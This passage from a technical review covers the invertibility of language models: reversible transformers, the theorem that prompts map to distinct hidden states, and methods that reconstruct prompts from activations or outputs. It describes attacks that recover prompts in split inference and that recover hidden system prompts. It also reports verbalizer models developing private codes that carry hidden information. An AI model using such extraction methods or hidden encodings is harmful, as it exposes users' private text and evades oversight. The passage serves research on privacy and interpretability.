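| Qwen1.5-MoE, fine-tuned (Liu and colleagues) | MMLU | 66.7% | 66.1% |

The differences are small and vary in direction. The memory savings are much larger. Gal and colleagues could train on about ten times as many texts at once on the same hardware. Liu and colleagues reduced peak memory from 65.4 to 39.5 gigabytes, a saving of 40%, although they state 49% in the text.

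The attention step in Liu and colleagues' block takes its queries from x₁, the stream it is updating, so the block isn't a true coupling block. Its inverse formula has x₁ on both sides, just as rearranging y = x + x² gives x = y − x². Liu and colleagues approximate x₁ with one round of iteration. They call the block a bijection, but its equations alone don't guarantee that different inputs give different outputs.

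In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) trained the largest reversible language model discussed here, with 120 billion parameters, on a single machine with eight GPUs. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model on smaller GPUs, reversibility raised the largest feasible batch size from 8 to 32. Shravan didn't train an ordinary 120-billion-parameter model for comparison because it wouldn't have fit on the machine. The project therefore shows that reversible training is feasible at this scale, but not how it affects accuracy.

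Some models described as reversible have no exact inverse. *R³Mem* (2025) adds small trained modules to Llama 3.1 8B so the model can compress a long context and later run backward to expand it into text. The backward run generates text from a learned probability distribution, so it may produce a plausible context instead of the original one.

### Rounding errors

The inverse formulas are exact only in exact arithmetic. In RevNet, rounding errors built up over the layers, but training with reconstructed states worked almost as well as training with stored ones. The design of Zhang and colleagues is more sensitive to these errors. Stepping back one block requires dividing by 0.5 or −0.5, which can double the error. Doubling at each of the eleven such steps in a 12-block GPT-2 would multiply an error by about 2,000, and Zhang and colleagues did measure substantial growth.

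Zhang and colleagues solved this by rounding all states to multiples of 1/512 and storing one extra bit per value for each block. They need the bit because halving whole numbers and rounding the result loses information. If halves round up, 7 and 8 both become 4, and only a record of whether the number was odd tells them apart. With that record, they recover every state exactly. The method works only during training. At inference, the model is an ordinary transformer with rounded states, and the inverse formula does not apply.

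Other designs also have to store information that the reverse pass can't recompute. *Sparse is Enough in Scaling Transformers* (2021) describes a reversible model whose layers select which rows of a weight matrix to use. The model stores these selections because recomputing them in the reverse pass gave worse results. A likely reason is that a tiny rounding error can change a selection, and the reverse pass then subtracts the wrong vector. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), reversible recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, have to store whatever their forgetting step discards.

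Little data exists on reconstruction error in the newer language models. Gal and colleagues discuss rounding but don't measure its effect, and Liu and colleagues state that their error is below machine precision but give no measurement. Recovering text should tolerate more error than recovering an exact state, since it only requires picking the right token.

### Keeping information without using it

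An invertible network can retain all the information in its input without using most of it to classify that input. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that is invertible all the way to its output. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the numbers in its final state serve directly as the class scores, and the others don't affect the decision. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, close to that of some standard networks, such as the 18-layer ResNet (30.4%).

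Researchers ran two images through an invertible network, combined the class scores of the first with the remaining outputs of the second, and ran the network backward on the result. The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. They could pair almost any image content with any set of scores this way.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the digit's identity was easy to extract from the numbers the network ignored in its decision. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on those numbers alone, and it misclassified 0.34% of the test images, slightly fewer than the original network's 0.39%.

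Jacobsen and colleagues also produced approximately the same failure in an ordinary non-invertible network, a 152-layer ResNet, by gradually adjusting one image until its scores matched those of another.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" argues that the training objective is at fault, because it rewards correct answers but gives a network no reason to use every feature that points to them. The paper tests this by adding a single pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position identified the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images, but its error rate rose to 73.8% when the pixel was removed. The invertible network's error rate rose to 57.1%. Both networks had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit itself.

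A second training objective, which penalizes information about the answer in the ignored numbers, reduced the invertible network's error without the pixel to 34.7%. On ordinary MNIST, it raised the error of a classifier trained on the ignored numbers from 0.34% to 27.7%. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time, so the ignored numbers still held a good deal of information about the digit, although Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that little remained.

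Training classifiers to withstand small changes to an image can make this problem worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) report in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained this way were more likely to miss changes that altered the image's class.

### From images to text

The algebra of coupling blocks applies to any kind of data, and the reversible language models show that it works for text in practice. The experiments on excessive invariance are harder to apply to text. Pixels can vary almost continuously, so running an altered state backward yields a usable image. A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the same procedure in a reversible transformer would usually give vectors that match no token, and an attacker couldn't type them. An image classifier also has only one label to predict and can ignore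 most of the picture. A language model is trained to predict every next token, which favors using much more of the input.

The mechanism behind the pixel experiment could still affect how language models identify roles. If the wording of a passage nearly always reveals its role during training, training does little to make the model rely on the role tags. A probe could then read the tag from the model's hidden states even though the model used the wording to identify the role. Only tests on language models can show whether this happens.

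## Can two different prompts end in the same hidden state?

An ordinary transformer has no formula for running its layers backward, but it may still map every prompt to a different hidden state. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that it almost certainly does, at least in exact arithmetic. The result holds for a single vector, the last layer's state at the last position, which is therefore enough to determine the whole prompt.

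A prompt includes its role tags, so a prompt with "delete the file" in user tags and one with it in tool tags must end in different hidden states. The states at the word "delete" must also differ, because with a causal mask each is the last state of a shorter prompt that ends at that word. The theorem gives no minimum distance between the states, and a real model rounds its numbers, so states that are very close could become identical.

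### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers models with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It makes three assumptions:

- Every component is a real-analytic function of the parameters.
- The initial parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one over the random start,

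s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T),

where r(s; θ) is the final state at the last position of prompt s, and θ_T stands for the parameters after T steps.

A function is real-analytic if it equals its power series near every point. Sums, products, exponentials and softmax are real-analytic, and so are GELU and SiLU, the usual activation functions (the σ in the feed-forward step). The older ReLU, max(0, x), is not, because it has a corner at zero.

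The whole proof depends on a property of analytic functions. If such a function is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. Otherwise its zeros form a set of measure zero (one with no volume, such as a point on a line or a curve in a plane). ReLU lacks this property, since it is zero for every negative x and positive for every positive x.

Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the states of two prompts,

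h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

In the toy example with cat = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1), let the state be w times the first embedding plus 1 − w times the second. The squared distance between the states for cat–dog and dog–cat is then 2(2w − 1)², which is zero only at w = ½, where the two prompts produce the same state. If w is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, it has probability zero of being exactly ½.

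The proof only has to show that h isn't zero everywhere, so it needs just one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. It doesn't require writing out h and solving for its zeros, which nobody can do for a real transformer. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off every layer, so that the last state is just the token's embedding plus its position vector, and choose those vectors so that the two states differ. If the prompts first differ at an earlier position, the proof uses one attention head that makes the last position attend almost entirely to that earlier one and copy its token. No trained model needs to look like this. Because h isn't zero everywhere, a collision between these two prompts has probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability of any collision is also zero.

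Training could still undo this. Suppose the loss in the toy example were (w − ½)². A gradient step of size η multiplies w − ½ by 1 − 2η, so with η = 0.5 a single step takes every starting value to exactly ½, and starting at random doesn't help. In general, whether a step can collapse a range of starting values like this depends on the determinant of I − η∇²L, where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the toy example, the determinant is zero everywhere. For the transformer's loss, Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is positive when all parameters are zero. The determinant is also analytic, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, a gradient step can stretch and bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten it onto the thin set where prompts collide.

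With η = 0.25, each step in the toy example halves the distance between w and ½, so after 20 steps the distance is about a millionth of its starting value. The two prompts never collide, but their margin has almost vanished. The theorem does not rule out training that shrinks the margin this way.

### Where the assumptions fail

Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models and found that all of them use analytic activation functions, but that is only part of the assumption. Several of the 18, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. A tiny change in the parameters can switch a token from one block to another and make the output jump, which can't happen with an analytic function.

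The proof also assumes that the randomly initialized parameters have a joint probability density, which is not quite true in practice. Developers usually initialize normalization gains to exactly 1 and biases to exactly 0, so the distribution over all the parameters has no density. A longer proof could probably close this gap.

Developers also rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to Adam, a more common optimizer, and to the states of every layer. It doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, although both are common. Low precision is the more serious problem because a computer can represent only finitely many parameter settings, so each has some probability of occurring. The probability that two prompts share a hidden state is then presumably tiny rather than zero,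 but nobody has calculated it.

Models with rotary embeddings are an important exception. To separate prompts of different lengths, the proof uses a table of position vectors like GPT-2's, which these models don't have. In a rotary model, a prompt of one token and a prompt of the same token twice end in the same state at every layer, whatever the parameters are. All the positions start with the same vector, so their value vectors are equal, and any attention weights that sum to one return that same value vector. The feed-forward step then treats all the positions alike, so they remain equal in the next layer.

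This is a true collision, and no random initialization can prevent it, because h is zero everywhere for this pair. Von Strauss allows for this in his version of the theorem, which states that at each layer the model is either non-injective for every parameter setting or injective for almost all of them. A start-of-text marker, which Llama's tokenizer adds, makes the two hidden states differ, because the marker's share of the attention falls as the number of repeats grows. The opening role tag of a chat prompt has the same effect, so the exception hardly matters for prompt injection.

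### Searching for collisions

To test trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶, a threshold that allows for little more than numerical noise. They found no collisions in any model at any layer.

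The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were almost identical pieces of code, most of which differed only in a few newlines at the end. The table gives the smallest distances in this test and in a second test that is more informative about mixing. The second test used 10,000 different Wikipedia passages, each 50 tokens long and followed by the same words, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy".

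| Model | Prompts | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | mixed | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | same ending | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| Mistral 7B | mixed | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Mistral 7B | same ending | 0.012 | 0.265 | 3.494 |
| Phi-4-mini | mixed | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Phi-4-mini | same ending | 0.087 | 2.302 | 18.913 |

(The paper also gives 1.274 as Llama's last-layer minimum in two other places. Either value is far above the threshold.)

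In the same-ending test, every prompt ends with the token "lazy", so the residual stream at the last position always starts from the same embedding. Any difference between the final states must have reached that position through attention. The smallest distances between final states are still larger than in the mixed test, probably because the mixed prompts include near-duplicates and form a hundred times as many pairs.

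Nikolaou and colleagues also ran what they call an exhaustive test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. That total fits Gemma, whose vocabulary yields about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would yield only about 13 billion for all ten. The arithmetic also implies that they compared continuations of the same prompt with one another. Such pairs differ in their last token, and the residual stream carries that token's embedding straight to the end, so the test provides little evidence about whether information about earlier tokens survives mixing.

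All of these searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts. With Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens. The searches also used mostly ordinary text, whereas an attacker could look for prompts whose states are nearly identical. Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately constructed their matching images, which random sampling would have been very unlikely to find.

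### Do deeper layers separate prompts better?

In Llama, the smallest distance between two prompts' states grows 620-fold from the first layer to the last. Nikolaou and colleagues take such growth as a sign that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. But the states also get longer with depth. Scaling every state in a layer by a hundred scales the distances between them by a hundred too, without making the prompts easier to tell apart in relative terms.

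Von Strauss separated the two effects in Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, he measured the distance from each prompt's hidden state to its nearest neighbour, took the 1st percentile of these distances, and divided it by the average length of the state vectors. The raw distances grew with depth, but the normalized ones stayed roughly flat, so longer vectors explain most of the growth.

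Raw distance matters when the noise has a fixed size, but rounding errors in floating-point formats grow with the numbers being rounded, so relative distance matters for them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows this in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. When the same prompt ran in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and FP16, the two states differed by 0.002 after the first layer and by 0.93 after the last, but the difference stayed below 1.3% of the length of the state vectors throughout.

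These errors are about as large as the smallest distances in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.001 and 0.620. The errors and distances come from different models, so the comparison is only rough. Still, it suggests that someone who compares a state computed in one number format with a table computed in another could confuse the closest prompts. Reproducing the model's arithmetic exactly avoids this problem, because the same prompt then always gives the same rounded state.

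Margins don't seem to shrink during training or in longer prompts. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, the normalized margin stayed at about 0.2 throughout training, rather than shrinking as it would in the halving example. In the pretrained models, it was also fairly stable as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens.

Von Strauss reports that one measure fell in longer prompts, the distance between two states divided by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. He concludes that a given edit moves the state less when the context is long. The data don't really support this, because he sampled pairs of prompts at random. Two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ almost everywhere, so the distance between their states is divided by nearly 512, and the ratio would fall with length even if the distances stayed the same. Measuring the effect of an edit would require changing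 only one token.

### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Nikolaou and colleagues quantized the weights of three models to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. They write that the smallest distances more than doubled, which is true of all three models at 8 bits. At 4 bits, only Phi-4-mini's more than doubled, while Llama's rose from 1.274 to 2.281 and Mistral's from 1.136 to 1.748.

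Quantizing a model's weights is a weak test of injectivity, because it produces another model that is usually just as injective and leaves the hidden states unrounded. Suppose a weight of 0.73 multiplies the inputs 1.00 and 1.01, giving 0.7300 and 0.7373. If we round the weight to 0.75, the results become 0.7500 and 0.7575, which are still different. Quantizing activations merges nearby states directly, because it rounds the results themselves. If we round the original results to the nearest quarter, for example, both become 0.75.

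Von Strauss ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally, stored its hidden states and then rounded every coordinate to a grid. He found no collisions at 8 bits and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

His theory predicts roughly where this should happen. He proves that prompts stay distinct as long as no state moves by half the margin m or more. Rounding to a grid with step δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and hence a state with d coordinates by at most √d · δ/2. There can be no collision if

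δ < m/√d.

Llama's states have 4,096 coordinates, so the guarantee requires a step smaller than m/64. Von Strauss set the step in each layer to 2R/(2ᵇ − 1), where R is the layer's largest coordinate and b is the number of bits. The guarantee therefore holds at 8 bits if R is below about 2m, and at 4 bits only if R is below about m/8. He reports that the 8-bit condition is consistent with the absence of collisions at 8 bits, and that the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions occur.

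The number 1,713 depends heavily on this choice of grid. If the largest coordinate in a layer is 60, the 4-bit step is 8, and every coordinate between −4 and 4 becomes zero. A single outlier can therefore erase most of the detail. Practical schemes often give each coordinate its own scale or clip outliers, and would probably produce fewer collisions. On the other hand, von Strauss rounded the states only after the model had finished. In a model that computes with 4-bit activations, rounding errors from earlier layers would also affect each later layer.

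### Distinct but arbitrarily close

Barbero and colleagues describe representational collapse, in which repeating the last token of a long text hardly changes the final state. This is consistent with the theorem, because states can come ever closer without becoming equal. If prompt length is capped, the gap between different prompts' states has a minimum above zero, though it can easily be too small for bfloat16 to distinguish the states.

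The near-duplicates in the collision search, which have trailing newlines, show a mild form of the same effect. The search doesn't seem to have included long runs of a single token, for which the states should be closest.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examines what happens to small perturbations in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding erases the smallest ones, and it can erase larger ones in bfloat16 than in the 32-bit format because bfloat16's representable numbers are further apart. But a difference erased at one position may survive at another, and a later attention step can bring it back. The difference is permanently lost only if rounding makes the states equal at every position that later layers can read.

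### How many prompts one state can distinguish

Finite precision also sets a limit that has nothing to do with training. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, assume that a model can't distinguish numbers closer together than some ε and that its vectors stay within a radius r. They prove that m vectors of d numbers each can then represent at most

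(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

distinguishable inputs. The term in brackets is about the number of steps of size ε that fit between −r and r.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 needs just under 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so in actual computation the map from accepted prompts to last states can't be injective. The theorem avoids this limit only because it assumes real numbers, which have infinitely many digits.

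Most of those prompts are gibberish, however, and real text is far more predictable. The ordinary GPT-2 large that Gal and colleagues trained had a loss of 2.699, or about 3.9 bits per token. At that rate, 65,536 bits could encode a typical text of almost 17,000 tokens. The limit also applies only to a single state. The states at all positions together gain another 65,536 bits of capacity with every token, so the limit never applies to a reader with access to all of them.

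A model can use far less than the full bit count. In an experiment known as cramming, researchers freeze a model and adjust a few input vectors until it outputs a given text. Meyer and colleagues found that each additional vector let Pythia-1B output about 137 more tokens. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each could in principle distinguish all texts of about 2,100 tokens. The 137-token figure doesn't carry over directly to the states that a model computes from a prompt, because cramming measures how much text a model can reproduce from a vector that an optimizer has designed.

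Information about the source takes up very little of this capacity, so if a model loses track of who supplied a passage, lack of capacity isn't the reason. A label for one of five roles takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. To record a role change in a prompt of 128,000 tokens takes 17 bits for its position and 2.3 for the new role. A complete record of a hundred changes therefore takes less than 2,000 bits, or 3% of the state.

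### From hidden states to output probabilities

A model turns its last state into probabilities for the next token by normalizing the state, multiplying it by a matrix U and applying softmax. Each of these steps could merge different states. Normalization, for example, discards their length.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch a proof that two different prompts almost never produce the same output probabilities. These probabilities are also analytic in the parameters, so it is again enough to find one parameter setting where they differ between the two prompts. They start from the setting that Nikolaou and colleagues constructed and choose U so that the two prompts have different most likely tokens. The rest of Nikolaou and colleagues' proof carries over, with the same assumptions and the same reservations about rounding.

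They use this result to show that a model's answers can in principle reveal a hidden system prompt. Suppose a model answers many questions under a hidden prompt. If we score every possible system prompt by how probable it makes those answers, the true one gets the best average score, and injectivity implies that no other prompt ties with it. This holds for averages over unlimited data, but with a finite sample, a similar prompt may score just as well.

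Rounding loses more information in the output scores than in the hidden states. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) examines Qwen3.5-4B, whose scores before softmax are typically between 1 and 8. In bfloat16, neighbouring values in that range are roughly 0.01 to 0.06 apart, so smaller differences between scores disappear. Repeating the last multiplication in 32 bits recovered those differences from the stored hidden states. Someone who sees only a model's rounded probabilities may therefore be unable to tell apart two prompts that have different hidden states.

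Someone who sees only the output text can infer even less about the input. In the test with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, every passage produced a different final state, but the model predicted "dog" as the next word each time. Similarly, a role tag can change a model's state and all of its output probabilities without changing any words in its answer.

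## Can the input text be reconstructed from activations?

The injectivity theorem implies that a hidden state identifies its prompt, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. In the paper that proves the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues also present SipIt, an algorithm that finds the right one in at most about a million tries, given the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. They left efficient recovery from the last position's hidden state alone to future work, and later attempts have recovered only part of the text.

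### SipIt step by step

SipIt relies on the causal mask. The state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, so once the first t − 1 are known, only one token is left to find. SipIt appends a candidate token to the known prefix, runs the model and compares the new state at position t with the observed one. It repeats this with other candidates until the states match, which identifies the right token, and then moves on to the next position.

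Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". At position 1, the reader computes the states for a, b and c, and only the state for a matches. At position 2, the reader tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches. This takes at most six tries, while there are nine possible two-token prompts. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in tries, because the search deals with one position at a time.

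SipIt still recovers the prompt if the observed states contain some error, as long as the error is less than half the margin. The margin is the smallest distance between the states that two different tokens produce after the same prefix.

SipIt saves time by using gradients to decide which tokens to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, about 90 of them meaningful sentences and the rest random tokens. SipIt recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds. The search took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first.

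SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a test of robustness to noise, but the same 4-bit model probably computed both the observed and the candidate states, in which case quantization introduced no error between them.

These results don't show that all the tokens mixed into a state can be recovered from that single state. Once the prefix is known, running the model on it reproduces everything that attention brought in from earlier positions. The state is then needed only to identify its own token, whose embedding the residual stream carried there directly. The reverse pass of a reversible transformer similarly recomputes the mixed-in part instead of disentangling it.

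### Gradient search without early guesses

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) study a search that has the same requirements as SipIt but is slower. At each position, they start with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown embedding and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's state resembles the observed one. They then look up the nearest real tokens and test them in order of distance.

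This method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web-text prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. With twice as many gradient steps and up to 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5%. They credit the gain to the larger number of candidates, but more steps alone raised the rate to about 84%. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods and was 27 to 47 times faster.

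The errors were mostly in very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens, so the adjusted vector easily ends up closest to the wrong token's embedding. The search rarely failed on names, digits or technical terms. Mistakes are also detectable, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch with the observed state many orders of magnitude larger than a correct token does. The failures therefore come from the search and don't mean that the state is ambiguous.

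### Split inference

In split inference, several computers each run some of a model's layers and pass the hidden states to the next computer. The text never leaves the user's machine, but everyone who runs later layers receives the hidden states at all positions and, if the model is open, also has its weights.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, reconstructed the embeddings of all positions together, then chose the nearest token for each. On prompts of up to 63 tokens in the 32-layer Llama-2 7B, they recovered 53% exactly from layer 2, 32% from layer 16, 27% from layer 24 and 4% from layer 32. They attribute the decline partly to deeper states containing fewer features of the input.

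The decline is weak evidence of lost information, though. The token-matching score, F1, rose from 69 at layer 16 to 75 at layer 24. By the data-processing inequality, the later states can't contain more information about the prompt than the earlier ones, so the search must have worked better at layer 24. The method also reconstructed a much longer text, a 4,112-token medical prompt, with an F1 of 87 from the middle layer of Llama-3 8B.

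Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, combine such a search with SipIt's matching rule. They observe that testing the whole vocabulary at each position would recover the prompt perfectly, but consider that this would take too much computation for a model with 65 billion parameters. They therefore test about 20 tokens per position: the ten closest to a reconstructed embedding and ten that are likely under a smaller language model. On airline reviews, they recover 93.2% of tokens from Llama-65B's states after 16 of its 80 layers, and 88.4% after 60.

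In one example, nearly all the errors are at the start of the review, and the rest of the reconstruction matches the original word for word. Every later token was matched using a prefix that contained those errors, so each state must depend strongly enough on its own token for that token to be identified despite some errors in the context.

### Trained inverters

Someone without the weights can instead train a second model, an inverter, to translate states into text. They can collect the many training examples this requires by running their own texts through the target model and recording the states. Dong, Meng and colleagues trained the translation model T5 on states from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It exactly recovered 61% of short prompts that resembled its training data, but none from a set of prompts averaging 177 tokens. An inverter trained on general conversations also did poorly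 on programming tasks. It produced fluent text but sometimes left out whole sentences.

Other inverters work from a model's outputs. In principle, output probabilities almost always identify the prompt, as Hu and colleagues argue, but output text identifies it much less well. *PTP* (2026), which trains a model to generate the prompt backward from the response, therefore counts any prompt that could have produced that response as a success. More outputs can help. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that an attacker has one response when recovering a user's prompt but can collect many when recovering a system prompt.

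Dong, Meng and colleagues used 479 short prompts for Llama-2 7B. An earlier method that reconstructs prompts from output probabilities recovered 25% of them exactly, and one that uses output text recovered 16%.

### From one state alone

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained an inverter to reconstruct text from only the last position's state. An adapter converts the state into several input vectors for a language model, which then writes out the text. With states from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructions of 16-token Wikipedia passages scored 0.48 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that ignores order. The score was about 0.60 for 8 tokens and 0.36 for 64.

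The reconstructions preserved the topic better than the details. In one example, a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list for the 80th, and 18 films became 14. The language model presumably filled in details that the adapter didn't convey. When Zhao and colleagues paired states with unrelated texts in training, performance collapsed, so the language model wasn't just producing typical Wikipedia text.

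Sixteen tokens need less than 1% of the bits in the state, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the missing words. Scores also kept improving as the training set grew to 640,000 passages, though more slowly toward the end.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) trained two inverters for GPT-2, one using a single hidden state and the other using the states at all positions. On 32-token texts, the single-state inverter got 7.8% of tokens right and recovered no text exactly, while the all-position inverter recovered 94% of texts exactly. Their training differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. SipIt also uses the states at all positions. Bell describes it as working from a single state, which would make the single-state inverter's poor result puzzling.

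The last state is harder to invert because tokens can't be confirmed one at a time. Running the model on a complete guess shows whether the guess matches, but not which token is wrong. Vec2Text, an inverter built for text embeddings, repeatedly corrects its guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target embedding. When Zhao and colleagues adapted it to last-position states, 50 rounds of correction brought no improvement on Wikipedia text.

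*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trains an inverter to recover only a prompt's meaning from one state. The training data consists of 2.68 million prompts and their states from Llama 3.2 1B.

| Method | What the reader needs | Model and layer | Prompt length in tokens | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SipIt (Nikolaou and colleagues) | weights, all positions | GPT-2 Small, any layer | 20 | 100% of prompts |
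| Gradient search (Słowikowski and Majewski) | weights, all positions | GPT-2 Small, last | 10 | 66.9% to 97.5% of prompts |
| Joint search (Dong, Meng and colleagues) | weights, all positions | Llama-2 7B, layer 24 of 32 | up to 63 | 27% of prompts |
| Search and matching (Qu and colleagues) | weights, all positions | Llama-65B, layer 60 of 80 | airline reviews | 88.4% of tokens |
| Trained inverter (Dong, Meng and colleagues) | examples, all positions | Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 26 on average | 61% of prompts |
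| Trained inverter (Bell) | examples, all positions | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 of 12 | 32 | 94% of prompts |
| Trained inverter (Zhao and colleagues) | examples, last position | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 10 of 32 | 16 | about half the words |

### Recoverable and predictive directions

Bell also asks whether the parts of a state that identify the prompt are the parts that matter for predicting the next token. In the middle layers of ten models, Bell found the 128 directions along which small changes to the state most affect the model's loss. The distance between neighbouring prompts along these directions was roughly √(128/d) of their full distance, where d is the width of the state, which is what 128 random directions would give. For Mistral 7B, whose width is 4,096, this is 18% of the distance, or 3% of the squared distance. Most of the difference between prompts therefore lies outside the directions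 to which the prediction is most sensitive.

Bell then deleted the 128 sensitive directions from the state, which hardly changed Mistral's predictions (a divergence of 0.06 nats). Keeping only those 128 directions drastically changed the predictions of modern models. The pattern was reversed in the GPT-2 family.

This doesn't establish which directions a model uses for prediction. One test keeps 3,968 of Mistral's 4,096 directions and the other keeps 128, so we'd expect the second to do more damage anyway. A direction can also be sensitive to small changes without being essential. For the largest models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 examples and found they weren't stable between halves of the sample. The result about distances is safer because it holds for almost any choice of 128 directions if prompt differences are spread evenly.

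Information about the prompt's identity and information about the model's prediction lie largely in different directions, but noise can't easily remove the first without disrupting the second. Bell tested 1,536 combinations of model, layer and Gaussian noise. No combination let the model keep its top prediction at least half the time while limiting the best attacker to identifying the prompt at most half the time. The attacker had to pick the prompt from a list of about 50,000, which is easier than reconstructing it without a list. Still, the result suggests that identifying a prompt does not depend on tiny differences that any disturbance would erase.

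### Turning activations into prose

A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model, the verbalizer, turns the state into a description, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a state. The two are trained together to make the reconstructed state resemble the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves.

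*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the state, not that the description is true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) notes that repeating the original input word for word would also satisfy the training objective. This would help recover a prompt but wouldn't explain how the model interprets it.

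False descriptions can also allow reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests a verbalizer that starts with deliberately bad guesses, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet its reconstructions were nearly as accurate as those of a verbalizer that had started with plausible guesses.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in descriptions of states from Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases in which a topic was known to be encoded. In a synthetic setting where the truth was known, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in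 which false wording carried information that only the paired reconstructor could use.

Qwen's states must contain at least some of the specific facts, because Dingeto finds that the model's output layer can use them to predict the next token. Dingeto concludes that the facts are largely absent because simple probes also recover them poorly. This goes too far, since the verbalizer and the probes may miss facts that are present.

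Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones near the end of training. When they applied the reward and penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language or a book's historical period better from descriptions of its states than from the text itself. So the descriptions can reveal information about a text's author that is missing from the model's direct answers. But this is an inference from style, which an attacker can imitate.

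### What a reconstruction reveals about source

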